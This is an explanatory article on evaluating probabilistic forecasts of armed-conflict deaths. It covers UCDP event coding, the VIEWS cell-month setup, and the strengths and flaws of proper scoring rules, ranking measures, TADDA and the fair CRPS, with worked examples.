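# Scoring probabilistic forecasts of armed conflict against simple historical baselines

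## What is forecast, and in what form

Conflict forecasting uses statistics to predict where organised violence will break out or continue, in which month, and how many people it will kill. Early systems made forecasts for whole countries. Several research groups now divide a region into small squares and publish a forecast for every square in every coming month, often as a probability instead of a single figure. Judging such a forecast requires a record of what happened, a score that measures how far the forecast was from it, and a baseline, which is a simple rule that a model has to beat to show skill. In this field the baseline usually projects past violence forward. Much of the evidence comes from VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, a public project at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) that also runs forecasting competitions.

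### From news report to death count

The usual source of outcome data is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose event dataset covers the world from 1989 onwards. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor uses armed force against another organised actor, or against civilians, and directly causes at least one death at a specific place and date. UCDP sorts events into three types. State-based conflict has a government on at least one side, non-state conflict is between organised groups with no government involved, and one-sided violence is the killing of civilians by an organised actor. The main forecasting tests count only deaths from state-based conflict.

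Full-time coders compile the events by hand. Every month they search newswires (chiefly Reuters, Agence France-Presse, Associated Press and Xinhua) and BBC translations of local news for words such as "kill", "wounded" or "massacre". They then check local media, reports by aid and human rights groups, and social media to settle doubtful cases. For each event they enter a low, a best and a high estimate of the deaths. Forecasters use the best estimate, which the coders consider most reliable, as the outcome. Högbladh (2026) explains in *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* that the best estimate can be zero for an event in the dataset because coders sometimes enter a positive number only for the high estimate, for instance when the only source for the deaths is plausible but possibly biased.

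Some of these coding rules matter a good deal for forecasts on a fine map. Each event gets a single pair of coordinates. When the sources name only a province, the coders assign all the deaths to one point, typically its centre, however widely the fighting spread. An event enters the annual dataset only if the two parties have killed at least 25 people in some calendar year, so a place with a few deaths from a conflict that never reached that threshold looks the same as a place with none. News coverage also varies between countries and decades. Högbladh acknowledges that the dataset is designed to make conflicts comparable rather than to give the fullest picture of any one of them.

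The counts are probably also too low. *The underreported death toll of wars*, which combines a survey of UCDP coders with a statistical model, describes an "intrinsic tendency to under-estimate fatalities". Strictly speaking, the forecasts predict the number of deaths that UCDP will record, so a model that correctly predicted an unreported massacre would be penalized for it.

### The cell-month

To get outcomes that a model can forecast, researchers divide the map into a grid. PRIO-GRID is a fixed world grid of squares measuring 0.5 by 0.5 degrees, about 55 km a side at the equator, and UCDP labels every event with the number of its square. The outcome for a cell-month, the unit that modellers forecast and score, is the sum of the best estimates of deaths for all events in one square during one calendar month. If a cell has two clashes in March, with best estimates of three and four deaths,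 its outcome for March is seven. PRIO-GRID assigns each cell to the country that covers most of it, but the total includes all deaths in the cell, including any in a neighbouring country.

The usual test area is Africa and the Middle East, which has 13,110 cells, or 157,320 cell-months a year. The limit is practical, because VIEWS makes its fine-grained forecasts only for this area, and PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to a funder, states that the project's database cannot support global coverage without extensive rewriting.

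Nearly all of these cell-months are empty. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, found deaths in fewer than 0.4% of them in the average month from 1990 to 2017. From 2018 to 2023 the share was higher, between about 0.8% and 1.1%, or roughly 1,200 to 1,700 cell-months a year. Of the 80 countries in the area, 32 had no recorded state-based deaths in any of those six years. Months without deaths are less common for whole countries than for cells. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, put the share of zeros worldwide at 99% for cell-months and 87% for country-months. A forecast of no deaths for every cell in every month would therefore be right about 99% of the time, but it would miss every cell-month in which people died.

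Death counts vary widely among the few cell-months that have any deaths. The median is 5 in the data that Mittermaier and colleagues used for training. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) lists 8,814 deaths between August 2024 and July 2025 in a single cell on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, and 7,296 and 6,926 in two cells in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Such a distribution is called right-skewed, or long-tailed to the right, because most values are small and a few are very large.

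A very small number of cells in one war can dominate a year's death total. The error that Mittermaier and colleagues report for a forecast of zero everywhere equals the average number of deaths per cell-month. Multiplying it by the number of cell-months gives about 18,000 deaths in the test area in 2019 and about 179,000 in 2022. Deaths rose roughly tenfold while the share of cell-months with any deaths stayed near 1%, and in 2022 those cell-months averaged more than 100 deaths each. Hegre and colleagues trace most of the extreme country-months of this period to the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, but only Ethiopia lies inside the test area.

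### Any deaths, or how many

A forecast for a cell-month can address whether anyone will die or how many people will. Whether anyone will die is a yes-or-no outcome, so the natural forecast is a single probability. *ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) describes the early VIEWS system, which produced monthly forecasts for Africa. It gave each country and each cell a probability of violence for every month up to 36 months ahead, separately for UCDP's three types of violence. These probabilities don't distinguish a village skirmish from the shelling of a city, since both count as "yes".

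The traditional forecast of the second outcome, the number of deaths, is also a single number, called a point forecast. An earlier VIEWS competition asked for point forecasts of the change in logged deaths. A predictive distribution gives more information by assigning a probability to every possible count. It also provides a forecast for the yes-or-no question, since the probability of any deaths is one minus the probability of zero deaths.

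In practice a predictive distribution is usually a list of simulated outcomes, or draws. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, preprint) describes the format for the most recent completed VIEWS competition: for each cell-month a team submits between 15 and 1,000 whole numbers, each a possible number of deaths in that month. If 970 of 1,000 draws are zero, the forecast gives a 3% chance of any deaths. If 4 of them exceed 100, it gives a 0.4% chance of more than 100 deaths. At 1,000 draws, one year of forecasts for the test area contains 157 million numbers. The smallest nonzero chance a forecast can express is 0.1% with 1,000 draws but nearly 7% with 15, so 15 draws are far too few for cells where the true risk is 1% or 2%.

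Mittermaier and colleagues use two models to fill such a list when nearly all outcomes are zero. The first, trained on all cell-months, estimates the probability that a cell-month has any deaths. The second, trained only on cell-months that had deaths, estimates the distribution of the number of deaths when there are any. If the first model gives 3%, they draw 30 values at random from the second model's distribution and fill the other 970 of the 1,000 places with zeros. This two-step design is called a hurdle model.

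### Why one number is not enough

The case for distributions rests on how much a single number hides when outcomes are mostly zero and occasionally enormous. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasts that share a mean. The first gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, so its mean is 0.01 × 120 = 1.2. The second gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of 2, and its mean is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 as well. (The published article has one death in place of two in the second forecast, which would make the mean 0.6.)

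A point forecast of 1.2 deaths could describe either a quiet district with a slight risk of a massacre or a place where a couple of people die in most months. An aid agency might stock a warehouse in the first and carry on as normal in the second. No other single number solves the problem. The most likely count, for example, is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, which distinguishes them but makes the first look perfectly safe.

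A further complication arises because the competition also accepted point forecasts. The organisers converted each one into draws from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts whose variance equals its mean. Applied to the number 1.2, the conversion produces a third forecast that resembles neither of the originals:

| | 1% chance of 120 deaths | 60% chance of 2 deaths | Poisson draws from "1.2" |
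|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Most likely count | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of any deaths | 1% | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of 10 or more deaths | 1% | 0 | under one in a million |

The organisers warned entrants that the Poisson distribution probably understates the uncertainty. For the quiet district the error is worse, because the distribution replaces the possibility of a massacre with a 70% chance of a death or two.

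The problem with the most likely count also occurs in real forecasts. In the 2018 forecasts by Mittermaier and colleagues, the most likely value rose above zero only for the most violent cells. Elsewhere, higher risk appeared only as a larger share of non-zero draws, so a map of the most likely values would have been almost blank, even in places where people were dying. Hegre and colleagues similarly argue that early warning is most useful before large-scale violence reaches a place with little history of it, which is when point forecasts cluster around zero.

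Distributions are harder to read and to check than single numbers. If a forecast gives a 1% chance of 120 deaths, one outcome, whether no deaths or 120, cannot show whether the forecast was right. Judging the forecaster takes many cell-months, and years can differ greatly, as the death tolls of 2019 and 2022 suggest.

### Who makes the forecasts, and who uses them

Governments and universities have worked on conflict forecasting systems for decades. The Political Instability Task Force, an early example, tried to forecast political crises two years ahead. Its researchers found that simple models with a few strong variables did as well as complex ones, at least when forecasting by country and year. Groups now forecasting at the level of grid cells include VIEWS, the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, where Mittermaier and colleagues work, and the Conflict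 Forecast team, which uses topics from a large body of news articles.

PRIO reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, among other things. Because of political sensitivities, PRIO rarely learns what governments do with them, so it is unclear how much the forecasts affect decisions. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations is working with VIEWS on a fund that would release money early when the risk of a food crisis rises, but the fund had not launched as of February 2026. In 2025, more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS datasets over 5,500 times from the United Nations' humanitarian data platform. As an example of what users want, PRIO describes a policymaker who would act sooner on learning that, besides the 10 deaths expected on average next month, there is a small chance of 1,000.

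The main test bed for forecasts of this kind is the 2023/24 VIEWS prediction challenge, which the German Foreign Ministry funded. In April 2023 the organisers invited researchers to predict the number of state-based deaths that UCDP would record, and to express their uncertainty as draws from a probability distribution. Teams could forecast country-months, cell-months or both. They presented preliminary models in Berlin that October and submitted final forecasts in June 2024, for six past years and for twelve months that had not yet begun. Thirteen teams took part. Hegre and colleagues count 24 contributions, while PRIO announced 23 models.

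Six of the thirteen entries in the organisers' overview cover cell-months, and their methods differ widely. The Munich centre submitted both the two-step tree models and a transformer neural network. The Conflict Forecast team used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with past violence and 15 news topics as inputs. Fritz and colleagues built a three-stage model that estimates the chance of deaths in the country, then the chance of deaths in the cell, and finally the number of deaths. D'Orazio used software to search automatically for the best combination of inputs, algorithms and distributions. Gleditsch and colleagues used features of the pairs of warring parties in each area.

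The organisers also supplied simple benchmarks, one of which forecasts zero deaths for every cell in every month. It is harder to beat than it sounds, and on some scores it does better than a rule that assumes last month's violence will continue. Whether an entry is good therefore depends on the benchmark it is compared with, the months covered and the score used.

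## Proper scoring rules and yes-or-no forecasts

Because almost every cell-month is quiet, the share of correct forecasts is nearly useless for comparing forecasters. Researchers instead use scoring rules, which convert a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Let q be the stated probability that at least one person dies in a cell-month, and let the outcome y be 1 if someone dies and 0 if nobody does. Lower scores are better, though some statisticians flip the sign and call the scores rewards. Researchers average the scores over all cell-months and rank the forecast with the lowest average first.

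Researchers still make yes-or-no forecasts, even though the main competition has moved to predictive distributions. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) trained a neural network on past violence alone to estimate both the probability and the size of all three UCDP types of violence in each cell, up to 36 months ahead.

### Why a score should be proper

A good score gives forecasters no incentive to report a probability they do not believe. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a condition on expected scores, where lower is better. Suppose violence in a cell-month has true probability p. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast q has a lower expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other q has a higher one.

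Some natural-looking scores fail this test, including the absolute difference between q and y. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p). Whenever p is below one half, this rises with q, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 30% minimizes her expected score by reporting zero. Nearly every cell-month has a risk far below one half, so a contest using this score would encourage forecasters to report zero almost everywhere.

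*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the absolute score as improper and the zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. The zero-one score counts the forecasts that fall on the wrong side of 50%. A forecaster who believes the risk of conflict is 30% gets the best expected score by reporting 30%, but she would get the same score by reporting zero, so the zero-one score cannot be used to distinguish a useful warning from a forecast of no risk.

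The Brier score, (q − y)², does separate them. Violence occurs with probability p and costs (1 − q)²; quiet occurs with probability 1 − p and costs q². So

Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The term (q − p)² is the expected penalty for reporting q instead of p, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) calls the score's divergence. It is very small when p and q are both small. For example, reporting zero for a cell with a true risk of 2% adds 0.0004 to the expected score.

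Published Brier scores follow one of two definitions, and one gives values twice as large as the other. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which deals with events about as rare as violence in a grid cell, uses the original 1950 definition, which gives the larger values because it adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". The doubling doesn't affect rankings, but it matters when comparing raw scores across papers.

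### The log score and the cost of saying never

The log score is the other standard choice. It equals −log q if violence occurs and −log(1 − q) if it does not, or in one line

Log score = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q).

The log score is also strictly proper. The derivative of its expected value with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, the score goes back to Good in 1952, and meteorologists call it the ignorance score.

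The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most in how they treat a forecast of zero. With natural logarithms, the logarithmic penalty for an outbreak is 4.6 if the stated risk q was 1%, 6.9 if it was 0.1%, and 13.8 if it was one in a million. The penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero and is infinite at q = 0, so a single outbreak in a cell-month with a forecast of zero makes the whole year's average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is 1, its maximum.

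Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example from solar flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts for 2016 and 2017 had an average Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a rival from Trinity College Dublin. But the agency's log score was infinite, while the rival's was 0.587. Statistical correction afterwards does not help. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) recalibrates probabilities with a logistic curve, which leaves a forecast of exactly zero at zero whatever the curve's parameters.

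Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the log score, with its infinite penalty, treats a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin". His objection has some force in conflict forecasting, where a zero can be an artifact of the submission format. If a model puts the risk in a quiet cell at one in 5,000, a team that submits 1,000 draws from it may well submit 1,000 zeros.

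The argument for the log score depends on who uses the forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that any proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted average of simpler scores, one for each probability threshold at which a user might act. Users should act above a threshold θ if a false alarm is θ/(1 − θ) times as bad for them as a missed event. For example, an aid agency that considers a missed outbreak 49 times as bad as a wasted deployment should act when the forecast probability exceeds 2%. The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, so thresholds below 5% get only a twentieth of the total weight. The log score weights each threshold by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 13 times as large at 2% as at 50%. Many users of early warnings would have to act on small probabilities, so the log score's weights look closer to what they need, provided that forecasters don't give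 a probability of zero to events they think possible.

### Skill scores and a worked example

Take 10,000 cell-months, of which 100 see violence. A model gives a probability of 0.5 to 100 of them, and half of those turn violent. It gives 0.005 to the other 9,900, which contain the remaining 50 violent ones. The squared errors add up as follows:

- 100 cell-months at 0.5 contribute 100 × 0.25 = 25.
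- 50 violent cell-months at 0.005 contribute 50 × 0.995² = 49.5.
- 9,850 quiet cell-months at 0.005 contribute 9,850 × 0.005² = 0.25.

The squared errors total about 74.7, and dividing by the 10,000 cells gives a Brier score of 0.0075. Forecasting the base rate of 1% for every cell would score 0.0099, and forecasting 0% for every cell would score 0.0100.

This model is plainly useful. It picks out 1% of the map and finds half the violence there. Yet its lead over the base rate is 0.0024 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, and after rounding to two decimals all three forecasts score 0.01. The usual remedy is a skill score, which expresses the gain as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would make:

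Skill = (reference score − model score) / (reference score − perfect score).

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of zero, so this simplifies to 1 − (model score / reference score). In the example, that gives 1 − 0.0075/0.0099, or about 24%.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Brier skill over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0075 | 0.038 | 24% |
| 1% everywhere (base rate) | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0 |
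| "Never" everywhere | 0.0100 | infinite | −1% |
| 10% everywhere | 0.0180 | 0.127 | −82% |

A team can avoid the infinite score by raising every zero to a small floor, but the score then depends on the size of the floor, which has nothing to do with conflict. With a floor of 0.001, "never" gets a log score of 0.070, and with a floor of 0.0001 it gets 0.092.

Raw scores also depend heavily on how many zeros the data contain. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022), in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, report that the same kind of benchmark model had an average squared error of 0.747 for country-months and 0.049 for cell-months. The error was lower for cells because less happened in them, not because the model forecast them better. The models predicted changes in deaths rather than yes-or-no outcomes, but zeros affect both kinds of score in the same way. The organisers wrote that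 such values "have no intrinsic meaning" and serve only as points of comparison.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a skill score is generally improper even if the score inside it is proper. As an extreme example, suppose an evaluator computes skill separately for each cell-month, against a base rate of 1%, and then averages. A forecaster who believes the risk in one cell is 50% and reports 50% gets a skill of 0.74 if violence occurs. If no violence occurs, the reference score is only 0.0001, and her skill is 1 − 0.25/0.0001, or −2,499. She would maximize her expected skill by reporting a risk of about 0.01%.

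The solution is to average the scores before taking the ratio. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by Murphy that the advantage from misreporting then becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A year of cell-months provides many forecasts but far fewer independent ones, because violence rises and falls together in cells in the same war.

### Measures that only rank the cells

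Many conflict researchers report a different kind of number, which measures how well a model ranks the cells from most to least dangerous. The best known is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. An analyst picks a threshold and flags every cell with a forecast above it. The hit rate is the share of violent cells flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of quiet cells flagged. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 traces a curve of hit rate against false alarm rate. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen violent cell has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen quiet one, with ties counting half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

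Average precision replaces the false alarm rate with precision, the share of flagged cells that turn violent. As the threshold falls, the hit rate, also called recall, rises in steps. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each step, weighted by the rise in recall. It estimates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR).

In the worked example, flagging the 100 cells at 0.5 gives 50% precision and 50% recall. Flagging the remaining cells as well raises recall to 100% and lowers precision to 1%. Average precision is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255, compared with about 0.01 for a random ordering. The ROC area is 0.747.

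Both measures use only the order of the forecasts. If the model had forecast 0.9 instead of 0.5, and 0.2 instead of 0.005, neither measure would change. But the forecasts would be much worse, because the model would assign a one-in-five risk of violence to 9,900 cells where the true frequency was one in two hundred. Its Brier score would rise to 0.047, nearly five times that of the base rate.

| Forecast | Brier score | ROC area | Average precision |
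|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0075 | 0.747 | 0.255 |
| Same order, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.0467 | 0.747 | 0.255 |
| Same hits, 500 false alarms instead of 50 | 0.0095 | 0.725 | 0.050 |

The last row helps explain why researchers who work with rare events often prefer average precision to the ROC area. That model flags 550 cells to find the same 50 violent ones, so ten of every eleven flags are false alarms, although its probabilities match the observed frequencies in both groups. The ROC area barely changes, because 450 extra false alarms are few next to 9,900 quiet cells, but average precision falls by four-fifths. Differences between models are also easier to see in ranking measures than in Brier scores, which differ in the third or fourth decimal. Some users need only a ranking. A team that can send monitors to 50 places, for example, needs to know which 50 are the most dangerous,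 but not their exact probabilities.

Average precision cannot be compared directly across datasets with different base rates. A random ordering scores the base rate, which is far lower for cell-months than for country-months, so a value of 0.25 is impressive for cells but modest for countries.

In *ViEWS2020*, Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2020) used AUPR to tune one of their cell-level models and to decide which models to keep in the ensemble, the combined forecast that averages many models. They dropped a model only if including it lowered the ensemble's AUPR by more than half a standard error. They used AUPR because the earlier system had separated dangerous places from safe ones poorly. Its average predicted probability for countries was close to the observed frequency of conflict, but it gave very few countries a risk above 0.75 or below 0.05. A forecaster who predicts the base rate everywhere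 has an extreme version of this problem, because her average is right but she gives every place the same risk.

Dimitriadis and colleagues accept the ROC curve as a picture of how well forecasts separate events from non-events, but they reject the area under it as an overall measure, relying on an argument by the statistician David Hand. For calibrated forecasts, the ROC area amounts to a weighted average over users' thresholds, like a proper score, except that the weights depend on the forecasts themselves. Comparing two models on ROC area therefore applies different weights to each. For measuring separation alone, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the discrimination term of the Brier score, one of the parts into which the average score can be split.

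### TADDA, a score for the direction of change

The 2020–21 VIEWS competition shows what can go wrong when organisers design a score to fit a purpose and check its incentives afterwards. The teams had to predict the change in deaths between the last month of data and a month two to seven months later, in logarithms:

d = log(deaths in the target month + 1) − log(deaths in the last known month + 1).

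A rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. The main score was the mean squared error. The organisers also wanted to credit models for getting the direction right, since escalation and de-escalation call for opposite responses, so they devised the Targeted Absolute Distance with Direction Augmentation, or TADDA. For a forecast f of the change d,

TADDA = |f − d| + penalty,

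where the penalty is |f| − ε if f and d lie on opposite sides of the band from −ε to +ε, and zero otherwise. The organisers set ε to 0.048, a change of about 5%. If a team forecasts +1 and the outcome is −1, it pays 2 for the distance and 0.952 for the wrong direction. A team that forecasts no change never pays the penalty, whatever happens.

*Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (Attinà, Carammia and Iacus, 2022), one of the competing entries, defined TADDA differently from the organisers. It penalised forecasts in the wrong direction by the full |f| and based the tolerance on the spread of the observed changes, so its TADDA values are not comparable with the organisers'.

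In the test window from 2017 to 2019, no entry beat the forecast of no change on TADDA. The outside committee that judged the competition used the mean squared error instead of TADDA for its accuracy award, because it judged that TADDA would favour models that predict almost no change.

Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, explained the result by working out which single number a forecaster should report to get the lowest expected score. For squared error it is the mean of her predictive distribution, and for absolute error it is the median. For TADDA, suppose she thinks a rise is more likely than not, and let π be her probability of a fall of more than 5%. If she reports a rise f above ε, her expected score is E|f − d| + π(f − ε). The added term has the same effect as an extra outcome of weight π at ε, so her best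 report is the median of this enlarged distribution. That median stays at ε until her probability of a rise exceeds (1 + π)/2.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 55% chance that deaths rise tenfold, a 30% chance that they fall and a 15% chance that nothing changes. Under TADDA, she should forecast the tenfold rise only if its probability exceeds (1 + 0.30)/2 = 65%, so she should forecast a rise of 5% instead. Under absolute error she would forecast the tenfold rise. If she thinks neither a rise nor a fall is more likely than not, her best forecast under TADDA is the median, which then lies inside the band. For most places on a conflict map, that median is zero change.

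Bracher and colleagues also calculated expected TADDA scores for a skewed distribution with mean 0.167 and median 0.120. The best forecast under TADDA is about 0.060. A forecaster who knew the true distribution and reported its mean would have an expected score of 0.219, slightly worse than the 0.216 from predicting no change. Most of the competition's teams had optimised for squared error, so they were trying to predict the mean.

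To test this on real data, Bracher and colleagues built a simple forecast for African countries in the same 2017–2019 window. They treated each country's death counts from the latest nine months as nine equally likely outcomes. From this distribution they took two forecasts, the mean and the value with the best expected TADDA score, and compared them with the no-change forecast and the VIEWS ensemble.

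| Forecast (country-months, average over lead times) | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month history, best report for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| Nine-month history, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |

The order nearly reverses between the columns. Forecasts based on the same information rank first or third on TADDA, depending on which number the forecaster derives from it. The winning forecasts were exactly zero 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the observed changes. Their gain over a forecast of no change is only 3%, and the test covers countries, not cells. The incentive to report zero is probably at least as strong in cells, though, because far more of the true changes there are zero.

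Randahl and Vegelius weighted their ensemble of Markov models to do well on TADDA, as *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* reports, but they still did not beat the no-change forecast.

The designers defended the score in 2022, before this analysis appeared. They told the committee that it was possible to beat the no-change forecast, since two cell-level entries had done so at some lead times in the true-future test. They conceded that a second version of the score, which treats zero as a separate direction, would have suited the competition better, and they suggested squared distance as another fix. That December, in a post about the competition on PRIO's website, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) still presented the score as a useful addition and suggested that similar measures could be used to train future models.

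The appendix by Bracher and colleagues covers both repairs, and neither removes the problem. With squared distance, the forecaster's best report is her mean shifted towards the 5% band. For a mean of 1 and a 30% chance of a fall, it is 0.78, a milder distortion but still not what she believes. With the second version, she should move her forecast away from zero sooner, but she should not forecast a rise of more than 5% until she is over two-thirds sure of one. A model trained on either version would learn the same caution.

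Bracher and colleagues suggest separating the two questions that TADDA mixes. An evaluator can score the size of the change with squared or absolute error and the stated probability of a rise with the Brier score. Or she can ask for the whole predictive distribution, as the 2023/24 competition did, so that forecasters don't have to guess which single number to report.

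## Scores for forecasts of the number of deaths

Scoring a whole predictive distribution is harder than scoring a single number because the evaluator has to compare up to 1,000 draws with one death count. Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2014) made an early case for scoring whole distributions in *Evaluating forecasts of political conflict dynamics*. They compared several models on simulated data and on conflict between China and Taiwan, and concluded that scores for single-number forecasts can mislead and that researchers should use several tools together, including CRPS.

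The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge ranks entries by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and also reports a binned log score and an interval score.

### CRPS

Let F(x) be the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and let y be the number of people who died. Hegre and colleagues define the score as

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. On a graph, F climbs from 0 to 1 as x grows, while the outcome is a single step from 0 to 1 at y. CRPS is the squared gap between the two lines, summed over all values of x.

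For death counts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the sum of the Brier scores for a series of yes-or-no questions: will more than 0 people die, will more than 1 die, will more than 2 die, and so on. The Brier score is proper for each question, so the sum is proper too. CRPS is measured in deaths. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of zero scores the number of people killed.

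Hegre and colleagues score two example forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, so its probability of more than k deaths is 10% for each k from 0 to 100. If nobody dies, each of these 101 values of k adds a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 1.01. If 101 people die, each adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 81.81. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. Each k from 0 to 119 adds 0.5² = 0.25, so the forecast scores 30 either way.

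| Forecast | CRPS if nobody dies | CRPS if 101 people die |
|---|---|---|
| A: 90% none, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 |
| B: 50% none, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |
| No deaths, for certain | 0 | 101 |

Averaged over the two outcomes, B scores better than A (30 against 41.41), even though A is the sharper forecast. But that average gives equal weight to massacres and quiet months. If 101 people died in one cell-month out of 100 and none in the rest, A would average 1.82 and B would still average 30. The forecast of no deaths ("never") would average 1.01, better than A because A overstates the risk tenfold. A forecast with the correct 1% chance of 101 deaths would average 1.00. That is only 1% better than "never", about the same margin that the base rate has over "never" on the Brier score.

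### Why 15 draws score worse than 1,000

Entrants submit draws, so the organisers compute CRPS from the draws themselves. For M draws x₁ to x_M, the formula in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (2026) is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x_m − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |x_m − x_l|.

The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, counting every ordered pair. Forecast A can be written as ten draws, nine zeros and one 101. In a month when nobody dies, the first term is 101/10 = 10.1. Of the 100 pairs, 18 are 101 apart, so the second term is 18 × 101/200 = 9.09. The difference is 1.01, as before.

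This formula puts small sets of draws at a disadvantage. Of the M² pairs, M compare a draw with itself and have a distance of zero, so the second term comes out too small on average. Let D be the average distance between two independent draws from a forecaster's distribution, and suppose that distribution is right. The outcome then behaves like one more draw, so the first term averages D. With the whole distribution she would expect a score of D − D/2 = D/2. With M random draws she expects

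D − (1 − 1/M) × D/2 = (D/2) × (1 + 1/M).

Her expected score is therefore 6.7% worse with 15 draws, the fewest the challenge allows, and 0.1% worse with 1,000.

A larger problem is that the formula can make honest draws score worse than zeros. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, shows this for the Brier score with a forecast of one draw. If an event has a 25% chance, an honest random draw has an expected score of 3/8, while always submitting "no" has a better expected score of 1/4. The distortion shrinks with more draws but does not disappear. When the true risk is 25%, a forecaster gets the best expected score by drawing from a distribution with a risk of 0 if she has two draws, 17% if she has four and 21% if she has eight.

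The same algebra applies to cell-months. Suppose more than k people die with probability q. M honest draws have an expected penalty of q(1 − q)(1 + 1/M) and a list of zeros has an expected penalty of q, so the zeros have the lower penalty whenever q is below 1/(M + 1). The chance of more than k deaths never exceeds the chance of any deaths, so in a cell where the chance of any deaths is below 1/(M + 1), a list of zeros has a better expected CRPS than M honest draws. That limit is 0.1% for 1,000 draws and 6.25% for 15, and nearly the whole map is below 6.25% in most months.

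Forecasters can reduce the loss by choosing their draws instead of taking them at random. Ferro cites Bröcker's result that the best M values to submit are evenly spaced quantiles of the distribution, at (i − ½)/M for i from 1 to M. For forecast A with 15 draws, these are 14 zeros and one 101. If A is right, that list has an expected score of 9.20, compared with 9.70 for random draws and 9.09 for the full distribution. Hegre and colleagues describe two teams that submitted quantiles in the country-level part of the challenge. But when the chance of any deaths is below 1 in 30, even the best list of 15 values is all zeros.

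### The fair correction

Evaluators can also use a fair version of the CRPS. Ferro calls a score fair if forecasters who submit random draws get the best expected score by drawing from the distribution they believe. The usual CRPS is not fair in this sense. The fair version divides the sum over pairs by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M², which leaves out the pairs that compare a draw with itself. For random draws from the same distribution, its expected value is the same with 15 draws as with 15,000.

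Where most outcomes are zero, the correction can remove the penalty for one very wrong draw. Suppose 14 of 15 draws are 0, the last is 10,000, and nobody dies. The first term and the corrected second term are both 10,000/15, so the fair score is a perfect 0. It would be 0 whatever the last draw was. The usual formula gives 44.4. According to *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring*, some weather modellers avoid this by mixing the two formulas in an "almost fair" score. Ferro explains why a fair score for yes-or-no events must not penalize a single wrong draw: otherwise, a forecaster who thought the event unlikely could gain by understating its probability.

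The correction in the fair version also works only if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes. Evenly spaced quantiles do not meet this condition, and neither do the death counts of 12 consecutive months in one cell, which the challenge uses as a baseline. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compared a forecast of 200 draws that did not meet the condition with a benchmark of only ten, and reduced the 200 to ten quantiles so that both forecasts had the same number.

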